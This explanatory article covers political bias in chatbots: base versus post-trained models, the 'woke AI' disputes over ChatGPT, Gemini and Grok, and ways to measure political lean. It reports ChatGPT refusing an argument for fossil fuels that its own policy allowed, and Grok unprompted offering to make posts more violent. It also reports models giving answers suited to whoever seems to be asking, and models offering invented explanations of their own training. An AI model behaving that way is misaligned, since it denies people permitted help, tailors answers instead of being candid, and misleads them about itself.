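# Political bias in language models, and attempts to build "anti-woke" or unfiltered base models

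## What is a base model, and what do people mean by calling one woke?

Political bias in language models is the tendency of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give answers that favor one side of a political dispute. Researchers have mostly found that these chatbots lean left. Critics on the American right, most famously the businessman Elon Musk, call such models "woke", and since late 2022 some of them have tried to build alternatives. Some of these projects train a chatbot to answer differently on politics, while others leave out the training that gives a chatbot its manner of answering.

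### From web text to an assistant

A large language model is a program that computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the program over trillions of tokens of mostly web text, which nobody has to label as true or false, left-wing or right-wing. At each position, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

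A program learns a great deal by being trained to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" followed by a worked solution. Predicting the solution requires the algorithm for multiplication. Predicting the next post in a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing. A base model is a program that has had this training but has not been trained as an assistant.

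The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so the whole sequence can be seen. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the larger model was first pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Next came mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. For this model, that was 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. These two stages and a short one on long documents took about 47 days in total. Post-training, which covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant, took about nine days.

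Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example prompts with the answers it wants, and the model learns to imitate them. The examples need not come from people. For a smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers, there were about 2.3 million, and two other language models had written the answers, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

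Preference training follows. People, or another model, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One common method first fits a "reward model" that predicts these judgments and then trains the assistant to score well on it; another works from the pairs directly. Both aim at the same result, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, state as a formula:

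new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the judges' slight preference for one gives it a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the favoured answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 50, it becomes about 148 times as likely. The model can therefore give one answer almost every time even if only a narrow majority of judges preferred it, which matters more for political questions than for questions about recipes.

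According to one influential view, post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches a model format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on judgments with known answers, such as whether a person or a machine had written a German text. Post-training changed how the models processed the text internally fairly little, which fits the view. But it could still make their answers considerably better or worse, so saying that it changes only style understates its effect.

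The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's message and can quickly rewrite. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company uses a system prompt to ask for balance on political topics, and that this makes a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Businesses that build on the model can write their own system prompts.

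### Many voices and one voice

A base model given the unfinished sentence "The government should ban" will continue it differently from one run to the next, because the software draws each token according to probabilities the model produces. One run might continue with assault rifles, in the tone of a letter to a newspaper. Another might continue with abortion, in the tone of a sermon, and a third with "nothing, because prohibition has never worked". These examples are invented, but the behaviour is typical. How often each kind of continuation appears depends largely on how often similar text followed similar words in the training data. An assistant given the same words will usually ask what the user has in mind, or list some commonly proposed bans with the arguments about them, and its response will vary little between runs.

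Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare the base model to an author who can write many characters, and post-training to choosing and refining one of them, "the Assistant". They are unsure how complete this account is, but it does explain why a base model can pass for a crude assistant without any post-training. In an early experiment, researchers began the document with fourteen sample conversations and let the model continue the pattern.

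Karouzos and colleagues measured this narrowing by drawing 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 and comparing how far apart the answers were in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning assistant kept 22%. On tasks with right answers, part of the loss came from the models giving fewer wrong answers. Versions that skipped the example dialogues and preference pairs and went straight to reinforcement learning (training by automatic reward) kept 93% on average. The narrowing therefore seems to come more from the examples and preferences than from further training in general.

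The contrast between base models and their assistant versions is sharper on political questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) tested Meta's Llama models on yes-or-no questions. The 70-billion-parameter base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 percentage points, so it stayed near an even split on most questions. Its assistant version averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 41 points, giving a firm yes to some questions and a firm no to others. An earlier OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, which does not amount to a political position. Base models often don't treat a questionnaire as a set of questions to answer, so their scores need careful interpretation.

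The assistant's one voice can be nonpartisan or strongly partisan. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude in training for setting out different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put American survey questions to an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Its answers implied an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden, which is more uniform than the opinion of any actual group of Americans.

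A base model that can write in many voices isn't necessarily neutral. The base models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) showed a political signal in much the same direction as the assistants, though a weaker one.

### Five things called bias

People who complain of bias in a chatbot may be complaining of quite different faults.

| Name | Example | Remedy |
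|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Writing the case against fossil fuels and declining to write the case for them | Training examples in which the assistant carries out both requests |
| Unequal argument | Three detailed paragraphs for one position, a few bullet points for its opposite | Comparing answers to paired requests and rewarding equal quality |
| Stated opinion | Announcing that the death penalty should not exist | Instructions or training to attribute opinions to the people who hold them |
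| Factual error | Pictures that show white historical figures as people of colour | Correction against the evidence, whichever side it helps |
| Loaded wording | Putting a user's political phrase in scare quotes | Terms that both sides accept, where such terms exist |

Most of these have happened. The death-penalty remark came from Sparrow, a research chatbot that Santurkar and colleagues cite. Becher (2025) recounts in *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* that the pictures came from Google's Gemini.

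Different kinds of political bias need different remedies. A developer can eliminate unequal refusals by having the model decline all political requests, but then it helps neither side. Equal treatment is the right remedy when a model argues better for one side than the other, but not when it gets facts wrong, because a false claim is still false when a party adopts it. Fact-checking, in turn, cannot make a model's opinion neutral on a question of values, such as whether a state should execute murderers.

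Developers categorize political bias in different ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also uses five categories, including refusals, one-sided coverage and personal opinion, but it separates language that dismisses the user's view from language that amplifies it. Factual error is not a category, and the company notes that a slant can appear "even when individual facts are correct". Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Two studies of "bias" can therefore reach different results without contradicting each other.

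### "Woke", "anti-woke" and TruthGPT

"Woke" began in African-American English as a word for alertness to racial prejudice. In the 2010s its meaning widened to include social injustice in general, and by about 2019 conservatives were using it scornfully for progressive views they considered intolerant or insincere. In a poll of 1,023 American adults, Ipsos' *Americans divided on whether "woke" is a compliment or insult* (2023) found that 56% took the word to mean being informed about social injustices, and 39% took it to mean being overly politically correct and policing others' words. Most Democrats (78%) chose the first meaning, while most Republicans (56%) chose the second.

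People who call an AI woke are accusing it of censorship, falsehood, or both. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, is mainly concerned with falsehood where it objects to the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Other critics object to refusals. Vice's *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’*, a report from early 2023, mentions users who were angry that ChatGPT would not write a story about why drag queen story hour is bad for children. These critics have a serious case, because many people draft and study with the same few chatbots, and a company that lets its chatbot argue only one side of a live dispute biases public debate, whatever its motives.

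Defenders of the safeguards reply that models repeat the hate speech in their training text unless something stops them. Vice reported that ChatGPT, even with safeguards, told one user that people from North Korea, Syria, Iran and Sudan should be tortured. The defenders also argue that blocking slurs doesn't suppress conservative arguments, and that "woke" is a political label with no technical meaning. The two cases are largely compatible because they concern different answers. Someone who wants ChatGPT to write the drag-queen story can also want it to stop recommending torture.

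"Anti-woke" is an even looser term. It can mean that a model refuses fewer requests, is more candid about facts, or leans to the right. Musk's own word in early 2023 was "based", slang that Vice defines as conforming to right-wing values. But Igor Babuschkin, the researcher Musk had recruited to lead the work, said at the time that the aim was better reasoning and factual accuracy, not fewer safeguards.

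The project dates to a post on 16 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, in which Musk warned of the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie". Fortune (2023) describes the post as a response to a complaint by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about users who coaxed offensive answers out of the software, while Vice describes it as a reply to a user who had asked Altman to turn off the "woke settings". Musk had helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. A new company, X.AI, was registered in Nevada by March 2023. In April, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned to create "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He complained that ChatGPT was learning to be politically correct. The chatbot that the company later released was called Grok.

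### Opposing a lean, or leaving the voice out

A developer who dislikes an assistant's politics can train it the other way. Whether that training pushes left or right, the result is still an assistant with one viewpoint, and the training may fix that viewpoint more firmly than intended. Dierking and colleagues trained three language models towards one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. The favoured side soon dominated the answers, including on topics absent from the training. With more training, the models also got worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly asked, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer that was. The size of the effect in a real product is uncertain, because the study used cultural values rather than party platforms and commercial post-training mixes many aims.

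The other approach is to publish an unfiltered base model, before any training gives it an assistant's voice. The phrase can mean that the makers skipped only assistant training, or that they also skipped some or all filtering, the removal of text from the training data because of its quality, toxicity or subject. Even a model released without assistant training may have been trained on instructions and answers, because mid-training such as Olmo 3's includes them. A user can get the conservative case on immigration from a counter-trained assistant just by asking, but may have trouble getting the progressive one. A base model can produce either, but the user has to write the opening lines of a document in which that case would appear.

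## What did the disputed answers about climate and ethics show?

The public argument about woke chatbots began when users posted screenshots of replies and others argued over what they revealed about the companies that made the software. Many of the best-known screenshots were about climate change. Others were about hypothetical emergencies in which someone has to say something offensive to save lives.

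### An argument for fossil fuels

Alex Epstein, the American author of *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, holds that energy policy should aim at human flourishing and that oil, gas and coal have done a great deal for it. Shortly before Christmas 2022, he asked ChatGPT for "a 10 paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". In a reply reproduced by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, ChatGPT declined because the request "goes against my programming" and cited the harm that fossil fuels do to the environment and to health. Epstein complained to Sam Altman that ChatGPT used to offer such arguments but now prohibited them, and that it had left nuclear energy out of its suggested alternatives. Altman answered that this was "unintended" and that getting it right would take time, according to *New Frontiers in Censorship and Propaganda*, a post on the group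 blog Chicago Boyz.

Other people got different results. One user asked for the case for continuing to use fossil fuels and got points about affordability, access and energy security. The Chicago Boyz blogger entered Epstein's exact words a couple of days later and got "a pretty decent essay" on the benefits, but did not save the text. Fox News Digital also tried in December, and ChatGPT listed ten benefits. Fox News reported that when it repeated the question early in 2023, ChatGPT refused on the grounds that the argument conflicted with "the principles of promoting sustainability".

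Chicago Boyz's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels* describes the blogger's second attempt, which went the same way. ChatGPT refused, this time citing scientific consensus. The blogger then asked what the best argument would be if someone else made one. ChatGPT listed ten points, including reliability, energy density and jobs, and ended with a reminder of the drawbacks. One of the ten was that fossil fuels are finite, which doesn't support using more of them. The model could evidently produce the case all along, and rephrasing the request was enough to get it.

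OpenAI's written policy was that ChatGPT should generally write an argument for whatever the user asks, unless the request promotes ideas or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. The policy was in its guidelines for reviewers, the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for use in training. OpenAI published part of these guidelines on 16 February 2023, and The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprinted that part. OpenAI's example of an acceptable request was "an argument for using more fossil fuels", which the assistant should provide "without qualifiers". In the accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have fulfilled and sometimes fulfilled requests it should have refused. It called any political biases that emerged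 from training "bugs, not features".

The guidelines don't prove that this was the policy when Epstein asked. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that they dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December after seeing how people used ChatGPT. The company may have added the fossil-fuel example because of Epstein's complaint. But the evidence doesn't fit a fixed ban well, because the same prompt produced both a refusal and a full essay within days.

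A more likely cause is how the model generalized from reviewers' ratings. OpenAI explained that it could not write instructions for every possible input, so reviewers rated answers to a range of example inputs and the model generalized from those. If reviewers marked down answers that denied climate science, the model could have learned to avoid praising fossil fuels too. This is an inference from the general method, but it would explain why the model kept giving a refusal that OpenAI didn't intend.

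An accidental refusal can still do harm, and the Chicago Boyz posts make a good case for this. They point out that courts and debating societies depend on people being able to hear the best argument for each side, and that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives a page of links. A student who asked ChatGPT for both sides of energy policy on a day when it refused to argue one of them would have received only the other.

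### Grok's answers

In 2025 a chatbot drew the opposite complaint. In May, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok 3 whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Grok reported the findings of two American science agencies, NASA and NOAA, alongside claims from people who play down the risks. Dessler, who had tested chatbots for years, said that earlier versions of Grok had not done this, nor had ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, a reprint from E&E News, reported the test.

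An E&E reporter then asked Grok the question three times, some days apart. Grok first answered that climate change is a serious threat but that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". The second time, it added that extreme rhetoric on both sides confused the issue. The third time, it wrote that the planet would endure and that people, farming and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks. The reporter thought many scientists would agree with that last point. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes.

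Climate Realism, a website of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation, praised Grok's answer as balanced. The word "urgent" gives that view some support, since it expresses a judgment about priorities as well as a forecast. Dessler objected that Grok had revived "well trodden denier talking points", and that setting a strong finding beside a refuted claim misleads readers about the state of the evidence. Which of them is right depends on the particular claim.

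The same article reports that Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who heads the French nonprofit Data for Good, found that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time, and that no other major model did so. The article doesn't give the number of questions, so it's unclear how precise that figure is. One misleading answer in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, whereas a hundred in a thousand would put it between about 8% and 12%. The misleading claims also varied in kind. Blaming solar cycles for recent warming is a factual error, but "transition solution skepticism", also on the list, can include reasonable doubts about cost.

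The campaign group Global Witness ran a more systematic comparison during COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025, and published the results in December as *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). Its researchers used new accounts with Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI, and began each conversation with a short description of an invented user. One user liked scientists, had supported lockdowns and trusted mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought that Covid-19 wasn't real and that vaccines were dangerous, and trusted online influencers. Neither description mentioned the climate. The researchers then asked the same seven questions as each user, including whether to worry more about climate or the economy, whom to trust on climate, and how to word a post that would get a lot of engagement.

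Meta AI gave both users much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some well-known climate sceptics to the conspiratorial user, but also stated the scientific consensus and warned that many of the sceptics' claims were disputed. Grok's answers differed the most. It recommended climate scientists and journalists to the conventional user, and a list of "climate truth-tellers" to the conspiratorial one. It told the conspiratorial user that net-zero policies were starving the planet, and cited a United Nations food projection that Global Witness could not find. It also offered, without being asked, to make draft posts more outrageous, with "more violent imagery".

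The two users differed only in their opening message, so this test is stronger evidence than a single screenshot. However, Global Witness appears to have run each conversation only once, so some of the difference may be chance. It also asked its seven questions in a single conversation, where early answers influence later ones. The group's standard for disinformation also covered policy views. It treated Grok's enthusiasm for carbon capture, a technology for removing carbon dioxide, as suspect because opponents of climate action also promote it. Press coverage in The Nerve further blurred the results by ranking ChatGPT "close behind" Grok, although Global Witness had stressed ChatGPT's warnings.

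At about the same time, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather saw something quite different on X, Musk's social network, where users can call on Grok in the middle of an argument. Sceptics who did so often got an answer they didn't want. In *Consensus machines*, Hausfather (2025) described Grok as "surprisingly consistent" in giving accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, though this was his impression from many exchanges rather than a count. This is compatible with the Global Witness result, because users on X often want to know whether a particular claim is true, whereas Global Witness's conspiratorial user announced a distrust of scientists and then asked for recommendations and for posts that would spread.

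Hausfather's explanation covers both cases. The wording of a prompt changes which answers are likely, but the mainstream answer on climate science is so common in the training text that users usually have to make an effort to get a different one. Including a paragraph in which they describe themselves as conspiracy-minded may be enough.

### Three questions about climate

These disputes are hard to judge because "climate" covers several questions, and each of the disputed answers mixed them together. What is causing the warming is a factual question, and the evidence has established that people are, mainly by burning fossil fuels. How bad the warming will be is also largely factual, but scientists give ranges because the outcome depends on future emissions, how strongly the climate responds and how well societies adapt. What to do about it also involves values, because someone has to decide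 how much present income to give up for future safety, and whose income.

| Answer | Cause | Severity | Policy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's argument for Epstein, early December 2022 | "Lack of concrete evidence" that people are the main cause | Consequences "greatly exaggerated" | Renewable energy is expensive and unreliable | The Post Millennial |
| ChatGPT's refusal to Epstein, late December 2022 | Fossil fuels contribute to climate change | "Serious consequences" for health | No argument for using more | The Post Millennial |
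| Grok 3, May 2025 | Treats NASA and NOAA as authorities | Urgency depends on perspective | Cites the view that adapting is cheaper than drastic cuts | Scientific American |
| Grok to the conspiratorial user, November 2025 | Asks whether climate data are manipulated | "Policy pain long before any weather pain" | Net zero causes hunger, inflation and job losses | Global Witness |

The first row is the answer that Epstein posted to show what ChatGPT used to do. It opened with a false statement about the cause of warming. A case for fossil fuels doesn't need that statement, and Epstein bases his own case on prosperity. OpenAI had good reason to stop ChatGPT from making the statement in its own voice, but not to stop it from arguing that poor countries need cheap energy. When ChatGPT refused, it made the opposite mistake by treating a true statement about the cause of warming as if it settled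 the policy.

Grok's answer of May 2025 was mostly about severity and policy, on which informed people disagree. Bjørn Lomborg, whom it cited for the argument about adaptation, accepts that people are warming the planet but objects to the cost of drastic emissions cuts. Calling that position "denial" stretches the word. Suggesting to a suspicious user that someone may have manipulated the temperature data is different, because that is a factual claim that the evidence contradicts.

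Grok's critics sometimes merged the questions too. The Verge described a scientific consensus that people cause climate change and that it "will have disastrous effects on society", as though scientists were equally sure of both. When E&E asked ChatGPT only whether climate change was an urgent threat, it answered yes and added that "urgent action is required". Most climate scientists would agree, but E&E had not asked for a recommendation.

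Climate sceptics have objected to this habit. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), published on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog Climate Etc., describes an informal test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, which their makers have since replaced. All three shifted towards "climate realism" when the author supplied alternative sources, but the shift would not carry over to a new conversation. The author concludes that chatbots present one school's assumptions as neutral fact and that users have no lasting way to correct them.

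The complaint is fair when a chatbot presents a policy preference as science. But the shift in the model's answers doesn't show that the sceptics' sources were better than its starting point, because a model that summarizes whatever documents it receives will also shift towards bad ones.

Asking the questions separately makes a political lean easier to locate. The climate app Earth Hero put separate questions to seven chatbots, including Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, and found in *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* that Grok was vaguer than the others about the human cause of warming. Grokipedia, the Grok-written online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is clearer on that point. Waldman (2025), in *Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate*, reported that its climate entry accepts that burning fossil fuels is the root cause of warming but also gives space to contrarian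 views. Whether that makes the entry biased depends on whether the contrarians dispute the physics or what to do about warming.

### Slurs, poems and a nuclear bomb

In early February 2023 the journalist Aaron Sibarium asked ChatGPT whether it would be acceptable to say a racial slur if nothing else could stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. AlterNet reported that ChatGPT replied that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur", even in that situation. Musk called the exchange "concerning".

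That November a user named Ted Frank recast the question as a trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to do one wrong to prevent a greater one. In his scenario, ChatGPT could save a billion white people from a painful death by saying a slur so quietly that nobody would hear. The free version would not agree to do it, according to Today in the Markets, and Musk called this "a major problem". PJ Media (2023) quoted Frank's summary that the problem was too ambiguous for ChatGPT to act on. When another user got a similar refusal with all the children on Earth at stake, Musk wrote that Grok "answers correctly".

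In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman and former Olympic champion, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that one should not, then called the question "a complex one", according to The New American's *Google AI*. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reports Musk's comment that AI reflects the mistakes of its creators.

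The critics objected to how ChatGPT ranked the two harms, rather than fearing that a chatbot would one day have to defuse a bomb. The commentator Ben Shapiro argued that it is plainly wrong to put avoiding a slur ahead of saving millions of lives. James Joyner, a professor of security studies, wrote in Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?* that the answer took rule-based ethics to an absurd extreme, and that Martin Luther King would have said the word without hesitation. If training has led a model to rank offence as worse than death, the same distortion could affect ordinary answers that get no public attention. ChatGPT could also have answered "yes, that would be acceptable" without using the slur, but instead it asserted a moral principle that almost nobody holds.

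Defenders of the safeguards found the exercise silly. Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* argued that no computer will ever be able to stop a nuclear war by saying a slur, while police facial recognition is already helping to put innocent Black people in jail. In this view, people who ask the question reveal more about themselves than about the chatbot. The argument shows that the bomb scenario is unrealistic, but it doesn't defend the chatbot's bad moral judgment.

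A better defence is that the answer was probably a side effect of training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid slurs, which is the right response to nearly every real request that contains one, and the model did the same with a puzzle that reviewers had probably never rated. On this account the answer was a real fault, much like the fossil-fuel refusal, but it did not reflect a judgement by OpenAI or its model that avoiding a slur mattered more than preventing a million deaths.

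A chatbot also has a practical reason to discount claimed emergencies, since users invent them to get around its rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die" as an example of an argument that should not change how the model interprets its higher-level rules. This applies when someone demands forbidden material, but the model can still give a sensible answer when someone only asks whether an act would be right. OpenAI later included the misgendering question in the Model Spec, and *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* (Robison, 2025) listed trolley problems among the things that ChatGPT was learning to handle.

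The answers were also inconsistent and didn't divide clearly by company. In the same month as the Gemini screenshot, the fact-checker Robert Graham put the Jenner question to Grok, which Musk had promoted as the anti-woke alternative. Grok replied that one should not misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason", the Daily Dot reported, while other users got more nuanced answers. Google's politics alone therefore can't explain this kind of reply. Futurism's *Gemini Gaffes* describes an attempt to reproduce an exchange in which Gemini had objected to the slur. This time Gemini answered that one may use it to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Futurism concluded that Google had quickly fixed the problem. Google may have done so, but a model can also answer differently on a second try without having been changed.

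Early in 2023 ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden, according to Fox News. Joyner, citing the Daily Mail, reported that it would also praise Kamala Harris. The poems are better evidence of bias than any of the emergencies, because the requests differed only in the name, no lives were at stake and there was nothing offensive to avoid. Altman called ChatGPT's bias a "shortcoming" that OpenAI was working on, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*. Joyner accepted that safeguards against abuse could explain why some subjects were off limits, but not why Trump was and Biden wasn't. Joyner also tried another of the Daily Mail's prompts, which included the word "women", and got much the same reply as the newspaper had. Changing "women" to "men" produced a quite different reply.

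### What can one screenshot prove?

A screenshot records one of the answers a chatbot might have given. If it is genuine and complete, it proves that the model could give that answer to that prompt on that day. Sometimes one example is enough to support a criticism. A chatbot should never recommend torturing people because of their nationality, so a single instance shows that the safeguards can fail.

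A claim such as "ChatGPT prohibits arguments for fossil fuels" needs much more evidence, because it is about how often something happens. If a model refuses a certain request 5% of the time and a hundred people try it, the chance that at least one of them sees a refusal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the model refuses 95% of the time, at least one refusal is practically certain. A viral screenshot of a refusal is therefore almost equally likely in both cases and does little to distinguish them. People post strange answers, and ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days of its release, so even an answer with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would soon have turned up.

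A result is better evidence of how often a model refuses if the person decided in advance to try once and report whatever happened. A refusal is then 19 times as likely from a model that refuses 95% of the time as from one that refuses 5% of the time. The repeat attempts by Fox and Chicago Boyz, which produced both essays and refusals, are therefore more informative about ChatGPT than Epstein's original picture.

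Comparisons also need to be repeated. Suppose a model has no preference between the parties but randomly refuses half of all requests for poems about politicians. A user who asks once for a poem about Biden and once for one about Trump has a one-in-four chance of getting only the Biden poem. The reverse is just as likely, but a user who gets that result may not think it worth reporting. If five separate pairs of requests all produce only the Biden poem, chance is a poor explanation, because it would do so only about once in a thousand times.

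A screenshot can also leave out what caused the answer. Global Witness changed Grok's recommendations with a few sentences at the start of a conversation, and a user can crop such sentences out of the image. The operator's system prompt doesn't appear on the screen. Some chatbots search for recent material before they answer, and Grok draws on posts from X, so its answers may vary with what people have been posting.

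A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, though people on both sides have relied on it. Chicago Boyz took the phrase "goes against my programming" as a sign that people at OpenAI had made the change deliberately. When E&E News asked Grok why its tone on climate had shifted, Grok wrote that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral". The article presented this as an acknowledgment. xAI did not comment. According to Branch, in *What We’re Up Against*, Dessler had independently guessed that xAI "specifically programmed" Grok to give both sides, and he may well be right. But a chatbot has no dependable record of its own training. When someone asks it for a reason, it generates a plausible one, possibly drawn from news stories about itself. ChatGPT wrote to Epstein that its programming forbade the argument, but within two months OpenAI had published guidelines telling reviewers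 that the assistant should write it.

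## How is a model's political lean measured, and which way do models lean now?

Researchers measure a model's political lean by asking it many questions, rather than relying on single screenshots, and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. They have given models political questionnaires, shown their answers to people of both parties, classified the arguments in their open-ended answers, and made them choose between candidates. Most of these tests have put most models left of centre, but how far left depends heavily on the instructions given with the questions. A recent exception came in October 2026, when a research studio made two leading models pick candidates for the American midterm elections, and one nearly always chose Democrats while the other nearly always chose Republicans.

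### Questionnaires

Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or mildly, with no neutral option. The website then scores them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, researchers give it the same statements and record which options it picks.

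The website keeps its scoring rule secret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a reconstruction that reproduces the scores almost exactly, while other researchers have devised rules of their own. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, labelled each statement by its political direction and then calculated:

score for one direction = share of its statements accepted − share rejected

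lean = (right score − left score) ÷ 2

A model that accepts every left-wing statement and rejects every right-wing one gets −1, while a model that accepts everything gets 0 because its two scores cancel out. This helps because some language models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason for testing free text as well. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 of the 62 statements as right-leaning, 20 as left-leaning and 6 as not political. Under a cruder scoring rule, a model that disagreed with everything could therefore be rated left-wing, because it would reject far more right-wing statements than left-wing ones.

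All eight models that Löhr and colleagues tested, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, came out economically left and socially libertarian, with economic scores from −0.57 to −0.92. However, the language of the quiz made a large difference. In Czech, GPT-4.1-mini's economic score moved 0.49 points to the right, more than half the distance from its original score to the centre.

A model's measured lean may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* describes an experiment with 587 political questions in which the questions and answer options stayed the same but the introduction changed. Some versions began with a line such as "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", others introduced a conservative Republican or a researcher from a named think tank, and one had no introduction. The paper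 concludes that these tests pick up sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that suit whoever seems to be asking. A bare list of survey questions might suggest an academic researcher, and some of the measured lean could be a response to that.

Questionnaires are useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and their results mostly agree with one another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing the researcher David Rozado, who found that models lean in the same direction on many such tests. But these tests mostly consist of general statements, and models may respond differently to actual proposals.

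Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on both general principles and particular laws in Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on laws in referendums. Sixty-six models answered the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models leaned left, as in earlier research. When given the texts of real referendums, though, they agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and Greens. Two models voted no on between 83% and 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. They seem averse to change, which a left-right scale can't measure. The study shows that a lean on general principles may not carry over to particular laws. It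 doesn't show that models would look moderate in the United States, where the political centre is different.

### Answers when the model need not pick

The best-known objection to questionnaires comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, 10 of which had used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the test without such prompts. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that chose most often, from the French company Mistral, chose no option for about a quarter of the statements.

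The researchers then read 100 of the answers in which the model did not pick an option. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and refused to answer at all in only 6. The usual instruction to pick an option had therefore made the model choose a side when it would otherwise mostly have presented both.

The researchers tried to force a choice with four increasingly insistent demands, the last of which said that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. The GPT-4 models ignored nearly all of these demands. Meta's Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the demands included threats.

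Small changes in wording changed the score. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Some changes in phrasing moved its overall position further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for 2020.

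These results make it hard to trust any precise estimate of how far left a model is. They weaken claims about direction less, because GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the chart under all ten phrasings. The researchers also objected in principle that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. That is right about ordinary conversations, but a forced answer can still reveal a preference that subtly affects longer replies, for example by changing which argument comes first. Researchers would have to examine longer replies to find out whether it does.

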